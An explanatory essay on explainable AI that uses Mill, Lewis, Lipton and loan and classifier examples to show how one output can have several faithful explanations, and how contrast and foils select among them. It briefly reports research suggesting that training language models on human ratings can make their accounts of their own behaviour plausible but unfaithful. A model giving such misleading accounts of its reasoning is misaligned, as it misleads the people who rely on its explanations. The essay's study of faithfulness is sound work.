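# Why one AI output can have several valid explanations: contrast and selection in explainable AI

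## What is being explained, and when is an explanation valid?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research looks for ways to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output, such as why a bank's model turned down a loan or why an image classifier labelled a photograph "spider". In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology offer the field, Miller (2018) describes a burst of work on explanation in expert systems more than three decades earlier, then a lull, then a revival as opaque machine-learning models spread. Researchers now have many explanation methods, and when they apply several to the same output, they often get different answers. More than one of those answers can be right, as a very small example shows.

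Suppose a lender's rule approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least 50 and debt is at most 20, or if the applicant has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not). The rule rejects an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 30 and no guarantor.

One explanation for the refusal is that the applicant had no guarantor, since a guarantor would have secured the loan whatever the applicant's income and debt. Another is that the applicant's income was too low and their debt too high, since an applicant with enough income and little enough debt gets the loan without a guarantor. The two explanations have no feature in common, and they would lead the applicant to take different steps, either finding a guarantor or earning more and reducing their debt. But they don't conflict, because both are true under the rule.

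Something similar happens with real data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a loan applicant called Alice, whom a neural network for credit risk rejected with high confidence. They explained the rejection with SHAP, a widely used method that gives each input feature a share of the output, and ran it twice on the same network and application. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. This only partly resembles the earlier loan rule example, which had two separate true explanations. SHAP relies on random sampling, so Alice's two lists may be noisy estimates of one quantity. We therefore learn very little by counting explanations, and need a standard for deciding which of them are valid.

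### The query and the why-question

A query is the input given to a model. For the loan rule, it consists of three values: income 40, debt 30, no guarantor. A why-question is a request that a person makes about the output. (Hwang and colleagues use "explanation query" more broadly, for the combination of data set, task, model class, explanation method and input.) A query to the loan rule has exactly one output, but a person can ask any number of why-questions about that output.

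Miller illustrates this with an imaginary dialogue. A system for classifying arthropods has labelled image J a spider. The user asks why it chose spider instead of beetle, and the system answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The user then points out that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the label was not octopus. The system answers that its function is only to classify arthropods. The image and the label are the same for both questions, but neither answer would help with the other question.

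Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, divided an explanation into the *explanandum*, the sentence that describes the phenomenon, and the *explanans*, the sentences that account for it. In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops a little before it rises. The explanans contains particular conditions (a glass tube, partly full of mercury, in hot water) and general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly heat passes through glass. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves the mercury more room, so the column falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the column rises. The drop and the rise follow logically from the conditions and the laws.

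On this definition, the explanandum is a sentence, not the event itself. "The rule rejected this application" and "the rule rejected this application and approved the neighbour's" can both describe the same rejection, but they call for different explanations. Miller takes an explanation to be an answer to a why-question, and the explanandum to be whatever the question takes for granted.

The loan case fits the 1948 scheme if the rule stands in for the laws and the applicant's three values for the conditions. The two short answers fit less neatly. "No guarantor" does not entail a rejection, because plenty of applicants without guarantors pass on income and debt. Hempel and Oppenheim counted such explanations as incomplete, as when people say that a car overturned "because" a tyre blew out at high speed, although nobody could have predicted the accident from that fact alone. The answers to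 the loan applicant can be true, but they are incomplete in the same way, since each gives only part of what John Stuart Mill called the total cause, all the conditions that together produce an outcome.

### Explaining, justifying and listing causes

An explanation gives the actual reasons for a decision, while a justification gives good reasons for it. Freiesleben and König (2023) draw this distinction in roughly these words in their polemic *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, and complain that XAI researchers keep losing sight of it.

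Explanation and justification can exist separately. A rule that rejected everyone whose surname began with Q would be easy to explain but impossible to justify. A lender might also have excellent evidence that people with debts above 20 tend to default. That would be a good reason for a debt limit, but it would not show that the limit played any part in a given rejection. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), people who want a decision justified want grounds to believe that it is fair, that the process followed the rules for such decisions, and that it rested on legitimate considerations. Telling a rejected applicant "You had no guarantor" does not provide any of these grounds.

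*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the US rule on notices to rejected credit applicants, requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why it counted against them. If an application passes automatic scoring and then fails a human review, the reasons must come from the review. These requirements concern the lender's actual reasons, whether good or bad. The document does not require a single method for selecting which reasons to state, and it describes two acceptable ones, which compare the applicant with different groups of borrowers.

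Whether a list of causes explains anything depends on what the person wants to know. For the loan rule, a complete list fits on one line. For a neural network, it could be a printout of millions of multiplications, all correct, that would not help the applicant understand the decision. Miller calls extracting and displaying a causal chain "causal attribution". He denies that this amounts to giving an explanation, although a person with the right training might work one out from it. This seems right for loan applicants but too strong as a general claim, because an engineer who asks what each layer of the network computed wants something very like the printout.

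### Two tests

An explanation of a model's output is valid if it is *faithful*, meaning true to how the model produced the output, and answers the why-question the person asked.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant, "We turned you down because you changed jobs twice last year." This explanation is unfaithful because the rule has no input for employment history and would have rejected the same applicant without the job changes. It is unfaithful even if the applicant did change jobs twice and people who change jobs often are worse at repaying loans.

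Now suppose the applicant has a neighbour, also with an income of 40 and a debt of 30, whose loan the rule approved because the neighbour had a guarantor. The applicant asks, "Why did my neighbour get a loan when I didn't?" The lender replies, "Your income was too low and your debt was too high." This is perfectly faithful, and it was a valid answer to the plain question of why the rule rejected the application. It does not answer the new question, because the neighbour's figures are identical. Only the guarantor separates the two cases. (The approval with which the applicant compares the rejection is known as the foil.)

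Neither test depends on the listener's preferences. Freiesleben and König separate two questions that are often confused: what counts as an explanation of a phenomenon, and which explanation is good for a particular person. The first question, they argue, is conceptual, and the two tests address it. Experiments with users are relevant to the second. Both the guarantor answer and the income-and-debt answer to the plain question pass the tests, which do not rank them.

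Hempel and Oppenheim required the explanans to be true. They considered the weaker condition that the available evidence strongly support it, but rejected this because an account could then be a correct explanation while the evidence favoured it and stop being one when new findings came in. People would instead say that the account had looked correct but never was. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, calls the truth requirement factivity and invokes it to argue that what AI researchers currently call explanations are a different kind of thing from the explanations that philosophers of science discuss.

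That complaint reflects a real difficulty, because explanations of large models simplify them and so lose information. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that a strictly faithful explanation method is a "unicorn", and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Freiesleben and König are less concerned about this loss. In their view, a method describes one aspect of the model and neglects the rest.

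An explanation can leave something out without getting anything wrong. "No guarantor" omits two of the loan rule's three features but contains no error. An explanation of the loan rule is usually either faithful or not, but for a complicated model such as a neural network, faithfulness is often a matter of degree. For example, "income matters twice as much as debt" might be nearly right for some applicants and badly wrong for others.

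### Why a convincing explanation can still be invalid

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the people who read it. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose engineers train a second system to explain a model's decisions, using explanations that people have written. The system will learn to produce similar explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to how the model made its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes that explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case here, because the judge has no reason to be on guard.

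Asking people whether the explanation seems right will not uncover the problem. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Showing that explanations help people make better decisions is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they trust the model more often when it is right, and their performance improves. Yet the highlights misrepresent what mattered to the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun's doctoral thesis (2026), therefore treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

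True facts about the world don't make an unfaithful explanation valid either. "People with low incomes default more often" is a claim about borrowers, and it could be true and well supported by data even if the lender's model ignored income. The risk of accepting such an explanation is greatest when a model has learned something odd. One image-recognition system from 2017 identified horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse pictures. An explanation that pointed to the mane and hooves would have fit what people know about horses but been false of that system. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against scoring explanations by how well they match human answers about which features ought to matter. An explanation can score well this way by resembling human reasoning, even if the model didn't reason that way.

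Miller remarks that if the aim is to win a person's trust, persuading them that a decision was correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. That may be true for the system's designer, but it does not make the persuasive story a valid explanation, and the person who asked presumably wanted to know why the decision was made. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training language models on human ratings of their answers may make their accounts of their own behaviour less faithful, and notes that most evaluations of such accounts measure plausibility.

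### Kinds of explanation

Explanation methods differ in what they use to explain an output. A *feature attribution*, such as one of Alice's SHAP lists, assigns each input feature a share of the output, measured against a reference input or set of inputs.

A *counterfactual change* is a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as adding a guarantor. Methods usually look for the smallest such change, but they measure size differently. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) observes that this leaves several valid counterfactuals for the same input.

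A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) studies these and what it calls *contrastive reasons*, sets of features that, if altered, would change the output.

An *account of internal mechanisms* describes the steps inside the model that led from input to output. For a program that runs the loan rule, the account might describe the order in which the program checks the three values.

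A *written rationale* gives reasons in ordinary language, and either the model itself or a separate system may write it. Sun presents three explanations for one fact-checking example. Two are written rationales, a free-text explanation and a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer), and the third only highlights words in the input.

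## Why can several explanations of one event all be true?

The loan rule's refusal had two true explanations because it depended on more than one condition. Almost every event does, as John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century in *A System of Logic*. He concluded that the cause of an event is strictly the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that people call one condition "the cause" to suit their purposes.

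### Mill on the sum of the conditions

Mill gives the example of a person who eats a particular dish and dies, but would have lived without eating it. People will say that eating the dish caused the death, though the death may also have required a particular bodily constitution, state of health and perhaps even state of the atmosphere. For Mill, the real cause is all of these conditions together, and "philosophically speaking" nobody has the right to call only one of them the cause.

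Mill explains why people name the dish as the cause of death. Eating it was an event, while the other conditions were states that might have lasted for years without killing anyone. Death followed once that event completed the set of conditions, so the eating and the death look specially connected. Mill thinks this is an illusion, since the death depended equally on every condition.

People don't always pick the last event as the cause, either. When a parliament's chairman breaks a tie, people sometimes say the chairman alone caused the new law's effects. The chairman's vote counted no more than any other vote in favour, but it is the one to mention if the aim is to hold the chairman responsible.

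In Mill's most detailed example, someone throws a stone into water and it sinks to the bottom. The sinking required a stone, some water and a throw, but citing these would only repeat the description of what happened. Three other conditions remain: there has to be an earth to attract the stone, the stone has to be close enough for the earth's attraction to outweigh that of any other body, and the stone has to be denser than water. (An ordinary stone would float in mercury, even with the other two conditions unchanged.) A person could cite any of the three as the cause without misusing English. Mill says that in scientific discourse it would be equally improper to treat any of them as the entire cause.

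Even an absence can be cited as a cause. People say that an enemy surprised an army because the sentinel was off his post. They mean only that the surprise would not have happened if he had been there. His absence did not create the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep, and Mill insists that a mere absence produces nothing.

A reviewer objected that the real cause was whatever lured the sentinel away. Mill replied that a bribe, for example, could have caused the surprise only through the sentinel's absence, which was its only direct effect. He therefore defined the cause as "the sum total of the conditions, positive and negative taken together". A full list of the negative conditions would be very long, so he grouped them under one heading, the absence of anything that would have prevented the effect. The missing guarantor is one of these conditions because, although it gave the applicant no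 bad marks, a guarantor would have prevented the refusal.

### Faust, Mephistopheles and the hearer

The same reviewer pointed out that when someone dies of poison, nobody says they died of having bodily organs, although the poison could not have worked without them. Mill agrees in a footnote, and explains that nobody needs to be told about the organs. The condition people single out is always one that "the hearer may require to be informed of".

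He then imagines a case in which the odd answer is right. Faust and Mephistopheles, the scholar and the devil of German legend, take poison together. Faust dies and Mephistopheles survives. Now it makes sense to say that Faust died because he was human and had a body. The poison affects Faust exactly as it would if he drank it alone, but the explainer is now comparing him with a spirit.

In this footnote, Mill anticipates two ideas that later writers developed separately, relevance to the hearer and contrast. To illustrate relevance, he notes that we can say a person drowned because he could not swim, since the word "drowned" already tells the hearer that he was in the water. To illustrate contrast, he notes that people asked why the army of Xerxes defeated that of Leonidas would say that it was a thousand times as large. They would not say that it fought, because both armies did. The modern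 theory of contrastive explanation turns this observation into a rule, the Difference Condition. People's choices of cause also look more orderly in the footnote than in the main text, where Mill calls them "capricious". Later research on causal selection tests that description.

### The argument in steps

Mill did not set out to show that one event can have several true explanations, but his account supplies most of an argument for it:

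1. An outcome depends on several conditions, which together make up its total cause.
2. "It happened because of C" is true, as a partial explanation, if C is one of those conditions. The statement does not mean that C was enough by itself, or that nothing else mattered.
3. If C and D both belong to the total cause, "because of C" does not rule out "because of D".
4. So one outcome can have several true partial explanations.
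5. People ask different why-questions about the same outcome, and different parts of the total cause answer them.
6. So several of these true explanations can also be valid, each as an answer to its own question.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Mill himself might have disputed. If "the cause of the sinking was the stone's density" means that density was the entire cause, it is false, and so is the rival statement about the earth's attraction. Under Mill's strict usage, then, all such explanations would be false. The argument needs the weaker claim that each condition is part of the cause.

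The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, defends that weaker reading. His example is a car crash involving an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. One person says the cause was the bald tyre, another says it was the driver's drunkenness, and a third says it was the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless. Lewis says all three belong to the crash's causal history, and he denies that any of these people disagrees with him about that. They differ over which part matters most for some inquiry, such as finding who is to blame or what could be put right. Calling something "the cause" need not mean that it is the only one, just as people say "the dog got in a fight with another dog".

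Lewis concedes that there is something odd about saying, with emphasis, that each of two things *caused* the crash, and reports that the philosopher Peter Unger finds this inconsistent. Lewis's reading seems right for most conversations, but it would not suit a lawyer who argues that the tyre caused the crash *and the drinking made no difference*. The lawyer is denying that drunkenness was a condition at all, and so contradicts anyone who blames the driver. The argument therefore applies to explanations that leave conditions out, but not to explanations that deny them.

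For Lewis, to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Insisting on the total cause would not avoid the problem, because that history is far too long for anyone to tell. The crash also depended on the availability of petrol and on the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. The answer to a why-question is therefore always partial, unlike the answer to "Who done it?", which can be complete ("Professor Plum").

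Lewis also doubts that an event has only one total cause. If a set of conditions at one moment was enough to produce the crash, then so was some later set, and perhaps an earlier one. The same is true in a simple neural network where each layer feeds only the next. Given the network's fixed weights, the values in the second layer determine the output, and so do the values in the fifth. An engineer could describe either layer completely without describing the other.

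### What does not follow

An event can have several true explanations, but not every statement about it is an explanation. Night has always come before day, but Mill denies that night is a cause of day, or even a condition of it. Daylight requires a sun above the horizon and nothing opaque in the way, and under those conditions there would be day even if there had never been a night. In his earlier paper *Causation*, Lewis notes that something closely tied to an event might instead be one of its effects, a by-product of its real causes, or a potential cause that something else forestalled. If a lender's rule doesn't use postcode as an input, an applicant's postcode could match the lender's refusals almost perfectly without being part of the cause of any of them.

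True explanations are not all equally good. Lewis lists seven ways an act of explaining can be unsatisfactory, and the first is falsehood. A true explanation may contain very little information, or tell people what they already know. It may address a part of the history they don't care about, or be too jumbled for them to find the part they want. The explainer may have been guessing, or may leave an earlier misunderstanding uncorrected. "We refused you because you applied" is true, since the lender could not have refused someone who never applied, but it is as useless as explaining that the stone sank because someone threw it into the water.

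The hearer's interests help decide which true explanation to give, but they don't make a false one acceptable. Lewis compares some philosophers' demands on explanation to the idea that a good explanation of any current event must reveal the sinister doings of the CIA. If a hearer wants to know about the CIA's role, the explainer should describe it or say that there was none. In Lewis's view, a false explanation gains no merit at all from being what the hearer hoped to hear. Similarly, a refused loan applicant who suspects that the lender disliked their accent deserves an answer, and under the loan rule the answer is that accent played no part.

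### Joint conditions, plurality of causes and overdetermination

Several causes can be related to one outcome in different ways, and only some of those relations make several explanations true. The conditions in Mill's examples are *joint*, meaning that they work together on one occasion and the outcome needs each of them. The stone sinks because of both its density and the earth's attraction, so an explanation that cites either one is true.

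In a later chapter of *A System of Logic*, Mill uses "plurality of causes" for a different idea, that the same *kind* of effect can have different causes on different occasions. Heat, for example, can come from the sun, friction, percussion, electricity or chemical action. Approvals under the loan rule also have a plurality of causes. The neighbour got a loan because of a guarantor, while someone with an income of 60, a debt of 10 and no guarantor would get one because of their income and debt. It would be false to say that the neighbour got a loan because of a good income and low debt, even though other applicants can get one that way.

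When any of several causes can produce an effect, accepting one explanation of a particular case often leaves less reason to accept the others. If doctors find that poison killed a man who died suddenly, they have less reason to suspect his heart. Miller reports that the psychologist Denis Hilton calls this *discounting* and distinguishes it from *backgrounding*, in which people still accept something as a cause but leave it out because it isn't relevant to what they want to know. Someone who learns that the refused applicant had a low income and high debt may background the lack of a guarantor, but discounting it would be a mistake because the refusal depended on that too.

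Mill was interested in plurality mainly because it makes causes hard to find. If two extremely generous people have only one thing in common in their upbringing, it may still have had nothing to do with their generosity, because generosity has many causes. Likewise, if two approved applicants both applied on a Tuesday, the day may have had nothing to do with their approval. Mill preferred to compare two cases that are alike except in one circumstance, such as the applicant and the neighbour, who differ only in the guarantor.

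In *overdetermination*, two causes are present and each is sufficient without the other. The usual example is a person hit by two bullets at the same instant, either of which would have been fatal. Loan approval is also overdetermined for an applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 10 and a guarantor. The rule would still approve the loan without the guarantor, and it would also approve it with the guarantor if the debt were 30. The guarantor and the good figures were each enough, so neither was necessary.

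Overdetermined outcomes are awkward for the argument, because step 1 assumes that the outcome depends on each of its conditions. The argument can still cover them, but only if "because of the guarantor" means that the guarantor was enough for approval under the rule, not that the applicant would have failed without one. On that reading, both explanations of the approval are true.

The original refusal was also somewhat overdetermined. Without a guarantor, missing either financial limit was enough to fail, and the applicant missed both. That is why the second explanation included both income and debt. If the lender had mentioned only income, the applicant might have found a better-paid job, applied again with an income of 60 and a debt of 30, and been refused again.

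Overdetermination is easy to confuse with *pre-emption*, in which one cause produces the event before another can. In Miller's example, a man presses the remote control to unlock his car, but his wife has already unlocked it with the key. The remote would have unlocked the car if she hadn't.

For the applicant with good figures and a guarantor, the loan rule does not determine which of the two situations applies. One program could check for a guarantor first and approve the loan as soon as it finds one, without reading the income or the debt. The guarantor then pre-empts the figures. Another program could check both routes every time. The two programs give the same output for every query. "The applicant's figures were good enough" is true as an explanation of the result under the rule, but false as an explanation of what happened when the first program ran.

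### Levels and kinds of explanation

The explanations so far differ in which conditions they cite. Explanations can also differ because people ask "why" in different senses, or describe the same process in more or less detail.

Aristotle distinguished four kinds of answer to a why-question, usually known as his four causes. Miller illustrates them with the question "Why does this pen contain ink?" The *material* answer is that the pen is made of a substance that keeps the ink from leaking out. The *formal* answer is that it is a pen, and pens contain ink. The *efficient* answer is that somebody filled it. The *final* answer is that pens are for writing, which requires ink. All four can be true of the same pen, but they are not equally informative. The formal answer would satisfy few people who had just watched the pen run dry and start working again.

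Not everything has every kind of explanation. Miller borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who splits "why" into "how come?" and "what for?" Ball bearings are spherical because their designers had a reason to make them that way. Planets are spherical because of physics and chemistry, and their shape has no purpose, so claiming one would not add a second true explanation.

Miller applies Aristotle's scheme to a system that classifies arthropods. Asking why the label was spider instead of beetle is a question about form. "Why did you infer that it had eight legs?" asks how the system detects features, so the answer would describe its procedure for counting legs. The question about the octopus is about the system's purpose. A fourth level covers physical facts about the hardware that runs the calculations. Miller wants researchers to be clear about which level they mean to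 explain, but he doesn't think every system must be able to answer questions at all four.

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a different set of levels for systems that process information. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, applies them to AI models. The computational level is the task, such as classifying images. The algorithmic level is the architecture that performs it, and the implementational level includes the specific settings and the hardware. Yao adds a social level because the models people want explained usually influence decisions about human beings. He classifies explanations as mechanistic or social and as particular or general, which gives four types. The loan examples here illustrate these types.

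| Type in Yao's scheme | What it covers | Example for the loan rule |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic (mechanistic, particular) | The mechanisms that contributed to one output | The applicant missed both financial limits and had no guarantor |
| Expectation (mechanistic, general) | How the model behaves across cases | Nobody with a debt above 20 gets a loan without a guarantor |
| Explication (social, particular) | One output, in a form that a particular person can understand | "With a guarantor, you would have got the loan" |
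| Role (social, general) | How the model's use fits its social setting | The lender uses the rule only for small loans, and staff can overrule it |

Yao calls this position explanatory pluralism. No type replaces the others, because each helps people change something different. A developer might use a diagnostic explanation to correct a particular output, while a regulator might need a role explanation to decide whether a lender should use the model at all. But the types depend on one another. Yao requires even a clear explication to match the mechanism that produced the output.

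Counting all four as rival explanations of one output would overstate how many there are. An explication may give the same facts as a diagnostic explanation in simpler words. Yao introduces role explanations to justify a model's use, which is different from explaining why the model produced an output. The fact that staff can overrule the rule doesn't explain why the rule rejected the applicant. It might help explain why the *lender* rejected the applicant, if an employee saw the rule's decision and let it stand.

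Some philosophers doubt that explanations of one event at different levels can all be true. When a person climbs a ladder, a physiologist could explain the movement by nerves and muscles, and a friend could explain it by what the climber wanted and believed. In 1968 Norman Malcolm argued that the same movement could not have both explanations. Jaegwon Kim reopened the question in his 1989 paper *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion*, where he defended the principle that no event has more than one *complete and independent* explanation. He reasoned that if the physiology is enough to make the person climb, the climb would happen with or without the belief and desire, so they seem irrelevant.

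Kim's principle does not affect the argument from Mill, because the explanations in that argument are all partial. According to *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (Moore, 2016), Kim also originally allowed explanations at different levels, so a psychological explanation could stand beside a complete physical one, provided that it depended on the physical one. He took the same view of mental causes but later dropped it, calling the idea of a dependent mental cause a "gimmick".

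Moore argues that there is at most one complete explanation of any causal relation between two events. If changes in the connections between brain cells completely explain why someone fell asleep, the explanation "she was tired" is unnecessary. Moore thinks this argument rules out psychological explanations if the mind is reducible to the brain, but not otherwise.

Moore's principle would count against the rule-level explanation of the lender's refusal. A trace of every step the computer took might completely explain the refusal, which would make "no guarantor" unnecessary. But Moore's case rests on parsimony, the principle that we should not multiply explanations without need, and an unnecessary explanation can still be true. We also have some need for the rule-level explanation. Yao points out that electrons moving in a processor realise a program, yet we can explain how the program works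 without describing them, and the general patterns would be hard to see if we did describe them. Someone who had only the computer's trace would still have to work out that a guarantor would have secured the loan.

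## How does the contrast in a question decide what answers it?

Faust and Mephistopheles drank the same poison, so Mill could sensibly explain Faust's death by saying that Faust was human. Later philosophers built a theory on comparisons like this one, starting from the observation that people who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened *rather than* something else. The outcome that occurred is called the fact, and the alternative the questioner contrasts it with is called the foil.

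Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but a poor one for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot was just as much a reason to do that. Another person might wonder why she opened the door and not the window, or why she opened it and Michael didn't. All of them could ask in the same words, but an answer that satisfies one of them may be useless to the others. Listeners can usually guess from tone and circumstances which alternative, or foil, the person asking has in mind.

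A foil is an alternative *outcome*, while a counterfactual is a supposed change to the *causes*. When the rejected loan applicant asks "Why did you reject me rather than approve me?", the foil is approval. "Suppose I had had a guarantor" and "Suppose I had earned 60 and owed 10" are two counterfactuals that both lead to that foil. The terms are easy to confuse because neither the foil nor the counterfactual happened, and Miller warns about this because some writers call the foil "the counterfactual case". *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) draws a similar distinction between questions. A contrastive question asks why the system did one thing rather than another, while a counterfactual question is a hypothetical about something it did not do.

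### The Difference Condition

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated the importance of foils in 1981 with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading a decent life. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) discusses this case and one that Bas van Fraassen published in 1980. The question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean why he ate it rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why Adam rather than Satan ate it. Adam's hunger could explain why he didn't throw the apple away, but not why he chose it over other fruit. It explains why Adam rather than Satan ate the apple only if Satan wasn't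 hungry.

According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2012), many authors hold that the foil affects whether an explanation is true, or at least whether it is appropriate. Suppose Adam was so hungry that he would have eaten the first thing Eve handed him. "Because he was hungry" then seems true as an explanation of why he ate the apple rather than giving it back, but false as an explanation of why he ate it rather than a pear. If so, two people who seem to disagree about whether hunger explains what Adam did may just have different foils in mind.

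In 1988, Germund Hesslow described the contrast as one between an object and a reference class. On his account, we explain why the object has a property that the other members of the class lack, so changing the class can change the answer.

Lewis proposed a test for which causes answer a contrastive question. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, if Q had happened. For example, in 1979 Lewis went to Monash University in Australia rather than to Oxford. Monash's invitation passes the test because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. His wish to go where he had good friends was also a cause of his going to Monash, but it fails the test because he had good friends in Oxford too, so it would also have been a cause of his going there.

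In *Making a Difference*, Lipton objects that the test is too easy to pass. If Oxford had invited Lewis as well, the Monash invitation would still pass, but it would no longer explain his choice. The test does even worse when a question compares two people. Suppose Smith and Jones both have syphilis, but only Smith develops paresis, a disease that untreated syphilis can cause. Smith's syphilis caused his paresis and could never have caused Jones's, so it passes Lewis's test, but it can't explain why Smith developed paresis and Jones didn't. The test would also let a lender explain why the neighbour got a loan and the applicant didn't by saying that the neighbour had applied, even though both of them had.

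Lipton's account borrows Mill's comparison of two cases that differ in only one circumstance. Mill used it to discover a cause, while Lipton uses it to decide which known cause explains a contrast. *A Reverse Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (Broadbent, 2007) quotes the resulting Difference Condition, which requires any answer to "Why P rather than Q?" to cite a cause of P that has no "corresponding event" in the case where Q did not happen.

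In the applicant's question about the neighbour, P is the neighbour's approval and Q is the applicant's approval, which did not happen. The neighbour's guarantor was a cause of P, and the applicant had no guarantor, so the guarantor meets the condition. The neighbour's application was also a cause of P, but it does not meet the condition because the applicant applied too.

The word "corresponding" rules out irrelevant absences. Cambridge did not invite Lewis in 1979 either, but that has nothing to do with why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton admits that he has no principled way to define which absences correspond, though he thinks it is usually obvious in practice. He also finds cases with only one actual instance awkward. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer where the mercury fell and the temperature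 did not rise.

The condition is easier to apply to Miller's imaginary arthropod classifier, which relies on this deliberately simple table:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

If the system labels an image "beetle", six legs explain why it chose beetle rather than spider, since a spider has eight. The explanation doesn't need to mention eyes, wings or stingers. If the system labels another image "fly", six legs don't explain why it chose fly rather than beetle, because beetles have six legs too. In the table, the two differ only in their number of eyes. The fly's six legs are still part of the total cause of its label, since the system would not have called an eight-legged animal a fly.

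### Contrasts within a case, between cases and over time

Sutton could not both rob banks and live honestly, but a fact and its foil do not always exclude each other. The neighbour's approval did not prevent the applicant's. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber distinguish three kinds of contrast, according to whether the questioner compares properties of one object, two objects, or one object at two times. In the examples below, the applicant last year had an income of 55, a debt of 15 and no guarantor.

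| Contrast | Form of the question | Loan example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an object | Why does a have property P rather than Q? | Why did you reject me rather than approve me? | You had no guarantor (or your income was too low and your debt too high) |
| Between objects | Why does a have P, while b has Q? | Why did you reject me but approve my neighbour? | Your neighbour had a guarantor |
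| Over time | Why does a have P at time t, but Q at time t′? | Why did you reject me this year but approve me last year? | Your income has fallen and your debt has risen |

The last two questions concern the same rejection, but their answers have nothing in common. The neighbour has the same income and debt as the applicant, so those figures can't explain why their outcomes differed. Last year's application also lacked a guarantor, so the lack of one can't explain why the applicant's outcome changed this year.

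Lipton makes the same point about a famine in India, an example he takes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An Indian peasant blames the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not keeping enough food in reserve. Lipton suggests that the peasant compares this year with other years, and the official India with other countries. If those countries also had a drought, the drought can't explain why only India had a famine.

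Lipton argues that people who ask why something happened often want to know what would have been different beforehand if it had not happened. That question is usually too vague to answer. If there had been no famine, for example, there might have been no drought, or there might have been full granaries. A foil makes the question more definite by specifying what would have happened instead and by holding fixed whatever the two cases have in common. The questioner doesn't need to know what those common features are. If an applicant and the neighbour have the same income, asking about the neighbour rules out income as an answer, even if the applicant doesn't know what the neighbour earns.

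A foil can also make an explanation more useful than a complete deduction of the kind Hempel and Oppenheim described. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke, and that God gives him a full explanation from which the smoke follows logically. Many of the causes it includes, such as the fuel supply, also contribute to the car's normal operation, so removing one might stop the smoke by stopping the engine. He needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Even Hempel and Oppenheim's account of the thermometer would probably not explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass, because it assumes that the glass stayed whole.

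Winikoff has turned the idea into an algorithm for BDI (belief-desire-intention) agents, programs that choose actions according to their goals and what they believe about the situation. One such agent wants coffee, and could get it from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. It fetches its own staff card, walks to the kitchen and makes coffee there. Asked only why it fetched its own card, it gives six reasons:

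- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had a card of its own;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann, the colleague with the office coffee machine, was out;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When asked why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the agent gives only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The algorithm works mostly by deleting any goal or condition that applies equally to the fact and the foil, such as wanting kitchen coffee, which required a card from somebody. The four deleted reasons are still true, and a different foil would bring some of them back. Ann's absence, for example, would help explain why the agent didn't go to her office.

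### Contrast in a structural causal model

Miller also defines contrastive explanation mathematically, based on work by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. His definition uses a *structural causal model*, M, which consists of variables and equations that link them. Some variables get their values from outside the model. A *context*, u, assigns those values, and the equations determine the rest.

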